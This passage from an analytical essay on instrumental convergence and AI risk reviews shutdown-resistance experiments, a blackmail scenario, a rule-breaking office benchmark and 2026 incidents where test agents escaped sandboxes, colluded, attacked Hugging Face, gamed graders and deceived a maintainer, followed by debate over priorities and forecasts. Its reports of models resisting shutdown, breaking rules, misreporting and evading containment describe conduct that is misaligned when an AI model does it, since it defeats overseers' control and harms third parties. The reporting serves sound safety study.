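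They can also distinguish instrumental self-preservation from a survival drive, in which staying on is itself a final goal. An agent that avoids shutdown only to finish its job should accept shutdown once the job is done, while an agent with a survival drive should still resist.

### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

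An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only after they wrote that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, then examined the same kind of test. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version.

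| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Instructions add that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one after its deletion | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

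The 7% figure makes Gemini look worse than it was, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save results or hand in answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. With the clarified instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 samples.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was often confused about the test's purpose. In 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning, that reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. One author compares this to an escape room, where a player told that picking up a key will end the game may assume the real puzzle is how to take the key anyway.

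Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. They acknowledge that resistance could return in a modified test and that Palisade's clarified prompts had worked less well than theirs. Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mainly trying to complete their task, and say they never claimed to have found a survival drive.

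However, instrumental convergence also predicts the result in the last row of the table. The models resisted shutdown when it would have stopped them from finishing their work, and accepted it once the work was done. A critic argued similarly in the comments below the post that the models had recognised that staying on was useful but gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the authors called this "narrow" instrumental convergence, which depends on the task, and said the experiment gave no extra evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might have produced.

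The critic replied that the danger doesn't require a general tendency, because an agent could conclude anew in each session that staying on would help. The author agreed that this was the crux, and expects the worst outcomes to be fairly easy to avoid if people can reliably override such reasoning with a sentence of plain English. The critic doubts that anyone can list every harmful means in advance. The sentence worked in this experiment, but the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to prevent.

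The results of Anthropic's blackmail experiment are harder to attribute to conflicting instructions. Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails indicating that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another version, the researchers gave models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities, but most still resorted to blackmail.

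That result fits instrumental convergence less well than it seems. A model that trusted the description of its replacement had little instrumental reason to resist, since its replacement would carry on the same work. Some models doubted the description, and others wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up. The scenario, with an affair and a five o'clock deadline, also resembles a thriller, and models may have continued it as one.

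### From a maths quiz to a catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. But the argument for existential risk also depends on agents resisting shutdown when their actions are about to cause a catastrophe, and he questions whether they would. Most goals are easier to pursue if the world doesn't end, so an agent about to cause a disaster may have reasons to let people stop it that a model taking a quiz does not.

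He gives four reasons for caution about the Palisade results. The models' task could not have caused any significant harm. The results came from a single study of a single task. Most of the resistance came from one model, Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. Clearer instructions removed the resistance in DeepMind's version.

The third reason is weaker than the others because Grok 4 stood out only when the researchers told models to comply with shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. Whether this counts against o3 and GPT-5 depends on what one expects an agent to do when nobody has mentioned shutdown, a situation that is likely to be common in practice.

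Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it could do with the button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad contrasts such an agent with his dog, which would rather eat the revolting things it picks up on walks but drops them when he asks, because his request changes its preferences.

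The models in DeepMind's test behaved like the dog once their instructions were clear. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce agents whose preferences depend on what people ask. It doesn't show that those preferences would hold when an agent had much more to gain by ignoring the request. Thorstad wants better evidence partly because the technical methods for guaranteeing shutdown make models perform worse, and developers need to know how often models resist shutdown before deciding whether to use those methods.

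### Shortcuts in office work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) is a benchmark designed to avoid the problems with the earlier tests. It tested ten models on seven tasks of the kind a remote assistant might do, such as keeping a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. The official solution to that task was to scale the service down, ask for more money and record the decision. But the model could also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. This shortcut was not in the prompt, so the model had to find it among the files and tools.

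Other shortcuts included disabling the controls that would shut down a virtual machine and leaving hidden notes for future sessions. Each task had eight versions, which varied features such as monitoring, the stakes and whether the official route worked. With three repetitions, this made 1,680 samples. Software checked whether the model had taken the shortcut, so the count did not depend on the model's stated motives.

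Models took the shortcut in 86 samples, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for about two thirds of these, with rates of around 17% each, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The total slightly overstates disobedience, because about 18 of the 86 cases came from versions where the rules allowed the shortcut.

When the shortcut was permitted, models took it about 8% of the time if it was useful and about 0.5% of the time if it was useless. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210 even though the shortcut was forbidden. Telling models that the stakes were critical made no difference, which counts against the idea that they were responding to dramatic language.

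In most cases the model tried the official route first and opened a document stating the relevant limits before breaking them. When the budget task had no permitted solution, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In another version of the task, Gemini Flash described its unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved".

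Simple precautions helped here too. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 samples where the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the block.

This is the best experimental evidence that today's models sometimes break rules because doing so is useful. It is weaker evidence of convergence, because three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the rule-breaking cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign that models were planning over time against their users' wishes. They also warn that the tasks were short, involved no real people and had no lasting consequences.

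### Does a model judge its own replacement fairly?

In April 2026, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues looked for self-preservation in models' advice in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios, each with the benchmark scores of two systems, and asked whether a company should replace the first system with the second, which had better scores on average. Each model answered every question twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor.

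A model whose advice depended only on the scores would give the same advice in both roles. The researchers counted a response pair as self-preservation when a model advised keeping the old system while playing it but advised replacing it while playing the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Biased models often invented costs of switching when they played the old system and dismissed the same costs when they played the new one.

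The bias was strongest when the new system was only slightly better, but a cautious manager might also reasonably keep the old system in that case. To check whether caution explained the bias, the researchers asked the models to judge as outsiders. The models' advice as outsiders usually agreed with their advice when playing the successor, so most of the bias came from models playing the old system.

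The design has a basic problem as a test of instrumental convergence, though. An agent whose goal is to serve the company has an instrumental reason to step aside for a successor that would serve it better. Resistance would therefore need another explanation, such as attachment to survival or loyalty to an assigned role. Loyalty to the role is the simpler explanation, since the prompt specified which system each model was and no model's existence depended on its answer.

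Longer reasoning also reduced the bias. One OpenAI model's rate fell from about 70% with little reasoning to 38% with a lot, although some of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. A low rate does not always show good judgement. In a version of the test that used real systems and their published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores.

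### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no open internet access and no permitted way to contact other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages through the company's own systems and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

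OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluation group, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. The three estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

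The agents were trying to pass the test, which required each of them to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. Many of the tasks were impossible, but the agents soon worked out how to generate the answers without doing the tasks. After reading a published description of the test, however, they concluded that an automated grader would check how they had found the answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this grader. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

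This sequence is close to what the theory describes. To pass, the agents needed to fool the grader. That required information, and they thought they needed access to another company's servers to get it. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Unclear instructions explain little of this, because their instructions specified the only acceptable method. The agents discussed that limit at length and worked hard to get around it.

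The other agents influenced some of the behaviour more than the task did. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI thinks training its models to work in teams may have encouraged the unauthorised communication. It also found that a training run used to produce the main model had rewarded similar kinds of cheating, so part of the behaviour may have been a habit learned in training. A few agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical".

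OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

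The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that everything was simulated and released malicious software that ran on 15 real machines. To publish the software, it needed an account, which required an email address. To get the email address, it tried to obtain a phone number and the money to pay for one. An experimental model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautious about treating these differences as evidence of progress because the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

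The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a third set of cases in runs where it had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

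AISI says nobody told the agent to deceive anyone and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, a situation similar to the blocked version of the office tasks. But agents also acted this way in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI can't say to what extent the agents believed they were dealing with real people.

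| Tester | Internet access | Scale of the incident | Did agents recognise real targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents broke through | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Yes, and many noted that the attack was out of bounds |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Six runs, three organisations | In some runs |
| AISI | Open by design | 19 actions in 10 runs | Unclear |

### Dangerous reasoning or careless testing?

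People who worry about superintelligence saw the OpenAI case as a small example of what they had predicted. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case of a company losing control of its AI so badly that the AI's actions would have been a serious felony if a human had done them. Cotra, one of the three investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, and OpenAI used the same term. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier calls such episodes "genie behavior", as in a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

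Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, blamed the companies running the tests, which in his view had told their systems to break into things and then failed to contain them. He told ABC News that the incidents were cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way". ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) also quotes Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who came to a more alarming conclusion, that models are now very capable and nobody knows how to make them safe.

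The testers' own reports support much of Sundararajan's criticism. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled the July response did not understand what was happening. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, and AISI admits it didn't reconsider the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

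Public accountability was also incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators could examine. Those dates excluded the later breach of OpenAI's own systems and most of the training period in which the behaviour developed. The investigators also had no access to the main model and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records. Gebru and colleagues' argument that responsibility belongs to the builders of AI applies well here, whatever the agents were reasoning about.

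Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. The programmer Simon Willison shared a commentary that raised the same possibility in *The first known runaway AI agent* (2026), and was puzzled that OpenAI had noticed nothing. A stunt is unlikely, because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents, and OpenAI later put its largest planned training run on hold. AISI, which has no model to sell, also reported similar behaviour.

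Poor containment explains how the agents could reach real organisations, but not why they attacked them. It also explains less of the OpenAI case than of the other two, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Still, ordinary safeguards seem to counteract much of the tendency. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, attempts to compromise infrastructure became more than 100 times rarer. Some incidents may still occur if a company runs enough agents.

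### No sign of a lasting drive to survive or rule

The agents' behaviour at OpenAI is hard to reconcile with a survival drive. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, because the results might help other agents. Agents acting as recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to take the risk. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents noted that their passwords had stopped working and waited. Anthropic reports that no Claude model tried to copy itself elsewhere or escape its test on purpose.

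None of this contradicts instrumental convergence, which treats survival as a means to other goals. Bostrom noted that software with many copies may not need any particular copy to survive, and these agents sacrificed individual runs for a plan that others could finish. They also tampered with records of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, their written reasoning was about deceiving the automated grader, never people.

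The incidents provide even less evidence that the agents wished to rule. The power they sought was access to computers, to complete tasks that people had set. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

All three organisations were also running hacking tests, in which agents are told to break into computers. An agent that goes too far in such a test has extended a method its users asked for, which is weaker evidence of convergence than the same behaviour in an agent with an unrelated goal. The office tasks in *Instrumental Choices* are a better test of convergence, and most models rarely or never broke the rules in them.

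## Why do others put superintelligence first?

Researchers who put superintelligence first claim that the next researcher or the next million dollars would do more good if devoted to keeping control of advanced AI, though they seldom call work on present harms worthless. They argue that far more people could die, that nobody could undo the loss, that the work has to start before the danger is visible, and that too few people are doing it.

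### Scale, and a choice between two programmes

The Center for AI Safety argued from scale in a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An unlikely disaster can matter more than a certain but smaller harm if it could kill enough people, even if we count only people alive today.

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes. The first repairs hospital software that misses sepsis, and will certainly save 100 lives. The second is alignment research, which lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by one in a million. On average, the second programme saves:

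8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

That is 80 times as many as the first programme. The two programmes are equally good if the research lowers the risk by 100 divided by 8 billion, or 1.25 in 100 million. If the risk starts at 10%, the research only has to lower it to 9.99999875%.

A cut of one in a million is a plausible figure for one person's work. If 10,000 people worked on the problem and together reduced the risk from 10% to 9%, each would account for one in a million on average.

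This calculation includes only people alive today, so someone who cares only about them can rank the second programme first. Longtermists also count people who might live in later centuries, which makes the break-even figure far smaller.

Critics distrust the calculation because nobody can measure a change in risk of 1.25 in 100 million. The funder can check whether fewer patients die of sepsis, but has no way to tell whether the research reduced the risk by that much or not at all. The research might even have increased the risk, since better-behaved AI is more useful and could attract money that speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

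Suppose the research changes the risk by one in a million, and the funder is 51% sure that it lowers the risk rather than raises it. The expected gain is then 51% of 8,000 minus 49% of 8,000, or 160 lives, which is still more than the hospital would save. At 50.5% the gain is 80 lives, which is fewer than the hospital would save, and nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish 51% from 50.5%.

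Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Whoever makes the largest claim can exploit anyone who always decides by multiplying the size of a reward by its probability.

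### Does a bigger danger need less proof?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends taking the risk seriously without calculating it exactly. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so serious. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal. Wrongly dismissing a threat to everyone would be the worst error of all, so Price puts the burden on those who want to set the threat aside.

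Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts for its booster rockets, warned that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

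Price was replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He doubts that the journal's editors had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty that such high stakes require.

Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but says the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, is wary of calling the risk "nonzero" because people take it to mean "very small". His own estimate of the risk over the next hundred years was close to the 10% that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested.

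This answers only part of the objection. A 10% risk is far more probable than the mugger's promise, but a single project's effect on that risk may still be tiny and unknown. Price's argument is therefore more useful to a government deciding whether to address the problem than to a donor comparing two charities.

His examples also show that actions requiring greater sacrifices should need stronger evidence. A weak suspicion can justify checking whether a model hides its intentions, because the check takes few resources. Halting AI development needs stronger evidence because it could delay medical treatments that save lives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the research and object to the drastic measures, which is consistent with Price's principle. Price himself thinks researchers should address both kinds of risk together rather than put superintelligence first, partly because decisions made now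 can limit what people can do later.

### Harms that society can recover from

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he saw meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). For many superintelligence-risk researchers, the important point is that the loss would be irreversible. Michigan eventually cleared people whom its software had falsely accused of fraud, and a legislature that passes a bad AI law can repeal it. People could not correct an AI system that was able to stop them, and instrumental convergence suggests that it would have a reason to.

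Present-harms researchers can reply that a society's recovery may mean little to the people it has harmed. Brian Russell, for example, still went through bankruptcy. Superintelligence-risk researchers can accept this, because they are comparing losses that people survive and can seek compensation for with one that might kill everyone. Still, "recoverable" describes Russell's experience poorly, and critics understandably find the word callous.

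Another reply is that present harms may add up to something permanent. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which advanced AI causes one overwhelming catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it cannot withstand a shock. If the accumulative account is right, people who work on surveillance or disinformation are already working on existential risk.

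A gradual decline usually gives people more chances to step in than a sudden loss of control does, but this is less reassuring if the decline weakens the courts and governments that would have to act. Disinformation, at least, has so far had little visible effect on election results, so a collapse caused by it looks distant. Concentrated power is harder to dismiss as a threat, because those who gain it can use it to block reform.

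### Starting before the danger is visible

The first serious accident with superintelligence might be the last, so people can't rely on trial and error to make it safe. Preparation also takes time. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories say that no such tools exist today and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Rivals who don't trust one another would need a way to check that everyone had slowed down, and they could hardly develop one in the weeks after a laboratory noticed something wrong.

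Superintelligence-risk researchers also doubt that today's remedies will work on much more capable systems. An auditor can test tenant-screening software by submitting invented applicants, because the software processes them just as it would real ones. But a model that recognises when it is being tested, as some already seem to, can behave well until the test ends, so this kind of audit may reveal little about how it behaves in actual use.

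Critics reasonably reply that early work can aim at the wrong target. Omohundro's 2008 talk was about agents that rewrite their own code until they are perfectly rational. Developers instead built language models trained on human writing, and researchers now spend much of their time on questions that Omohundro had no reason to ask, such as whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

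Some remedies for present harms may also help with superintelligence. Laws that make companies liable, and regulators who can inspect a company's records, would be useful whatever future AI systems are like. ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards worked when OpenAI repeated its hacking test, which is encouraging for current models but doesn't guarantee that they would work on models that are better at finding gaps.

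### Is superintelligence still neglected?

Superintelligence-risk researchers argue that their problem is more neglected than present harms, and that an extra person usually achieves more on a neglected problem because the easier discoveries are still available. Courts, election officials, fraud investigators and journalists already deal with discrimination, disinformation and theft, whether or not AI is involved, but none of them has the job of making sure that a superintelligent agent accepts correction.

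This comparison includes many people who know little about AI. A problem can also have many officials in charge of it and still get little effective attention. For example, Michigan's software accused thousands of innocent people even though employment courts existed.

Neglect is also a weaker argument than it was when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The leading AI companies now employ alignment researchers, and they have a commercial reason to, since customers want models that follow instructions. Nobody earns comparable profits by helping people wrongly rejected by a screening tool. Whether alignment is neglected depends partly on what counts as alignment. Training a chatbot to follow instructions is well funded, but it may contribute little to controlling a system that understands its instructions and pursues other goals.

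### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Many forecasters now expect superintelligence within a few years, and some of them changed their minds only recently. This weakens what was for years the easiest reply to all these arguments, that superintelligence was too far away to matter.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed since the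 Q1 update.

The next revision was much larger. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

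One estimate changed the AI Futures Project's forecast the most. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If it were 1.3, and AI were still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

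Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The model may have been wrong, as its builders concluded, or METR's estimate may be too high. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Recent experience is still a reason to take the short forecasts seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions made over the previous 18 months, including Todd's own, with what happened.

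| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

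Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions change slowly has therefore proved more accurate than most people's expectations about the technology.

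### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The forecasts with the earliest dates for superintelligence assume that AI models will increasingly help to build their successors, making each generation faster to develop. The evidence for this is mixed.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed one new model's unusually strong results to more computing power and organisational investment.

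Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that on 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements can be reconciled. In that article, self-improvement includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which is compatible with human involvement in 88% of code changes. AI can also do more of the work without speeding up progress if the remaining problems are getting harder.

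Writing code faster doesn't remove every delay. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers also face unclear goals, and that it can take a long time to learn whether a new idea improved a model. It cites a small study in which experts on AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that six years of progress would soon fit into two. Superforecasters gave 8%, though Todd says they have lately been the least reliable group on AI.

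Some AI programs can already rewrite themselves. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which proposes and tests changes to its own code, including some that make it better at making further changes. Such results don't show that general intelligence would keep accelerating by itself, since the program might run out of useful changes.

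Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, though academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff may be better informed because they see unpublished models, but they also work among colleagues who expect rapid progress. The interviewees worried most often about concentrated power, a concern that present-harms researchers share, and about progress happening out of public view.

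### Sooner doesn't mean more likely

When Andrew Ng compared fear of superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars, he assumed that superintelligence was far off. The comparison fails if the November forecasts are even roughly right, so a critic has to argue either that they are wrong or that superintelligence will probably turn out well. Researchers in the 1960s also expected human-level machines soon, which is a reason to doubt the forecasts.

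If timelines are short, some work on superintelligence would also come too late. A doctoral student who starts a five-year project now would finish years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human researchers. They think companies are not on track to align such a system in time, so they put most of their hope in a pause, or at least slower development.

But the date superintelligence arrives doesn't directly determine how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could expect superintelligence in 2028 and think it will almost certainly be safe, or expect it in 2060 and think it will probably kill everyone. A short timeline makes disaster more likely only by leaving less time to prevent it.

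Surveys give some idea of how AI researchers see that chance. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and included a question on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

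These answers depend on the wording of the question. In the same survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but even odds of machines being able to do every job only by 2116, although the two questions seem nearly equivalent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the extinction question was framed. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings of the method have made the results look less robust than they are.

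The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not prominent in the replies. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked and still worry more about something else from day to day. Price would call that a mistake, because a 5% risk to everyone is far higher than any risk engineers accept for aircraft.

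Researchers seem to have become more cautious about the speed of AI development. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so the change in opinion may be smaller than those figures suggest.

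*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support such percentages and that they make personal beliefs sound like measurements. This criticism applies equally to LeCun's and Yampolskiy's figures.

The estimates also differ in the periods and conditions they cover, so their average would mean little. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. His estimate could therefore be right even if governments act and no catastrophe follows.

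## Is instrumental convergence what motivates alignment work?

Instrumental convergence explains why an AI would seek power in Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe, but a researcher can work on alignment without accepting that argument or even knowing the term. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with ideas like this one and how dangerous they thought advanced AI was. The survey shows how closely concern about AI correlates with knowledge of these ideas, but it is only indirect evidence about motives because Field did not ask the experts why they had chosen their work.

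### What 111 AI experts knew

Field emailed 1,090 people who had a published paper or at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning, and about 10% replied. Most people on the list had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Field acknowledges that people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

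Respondents rated their familiarity with each term on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
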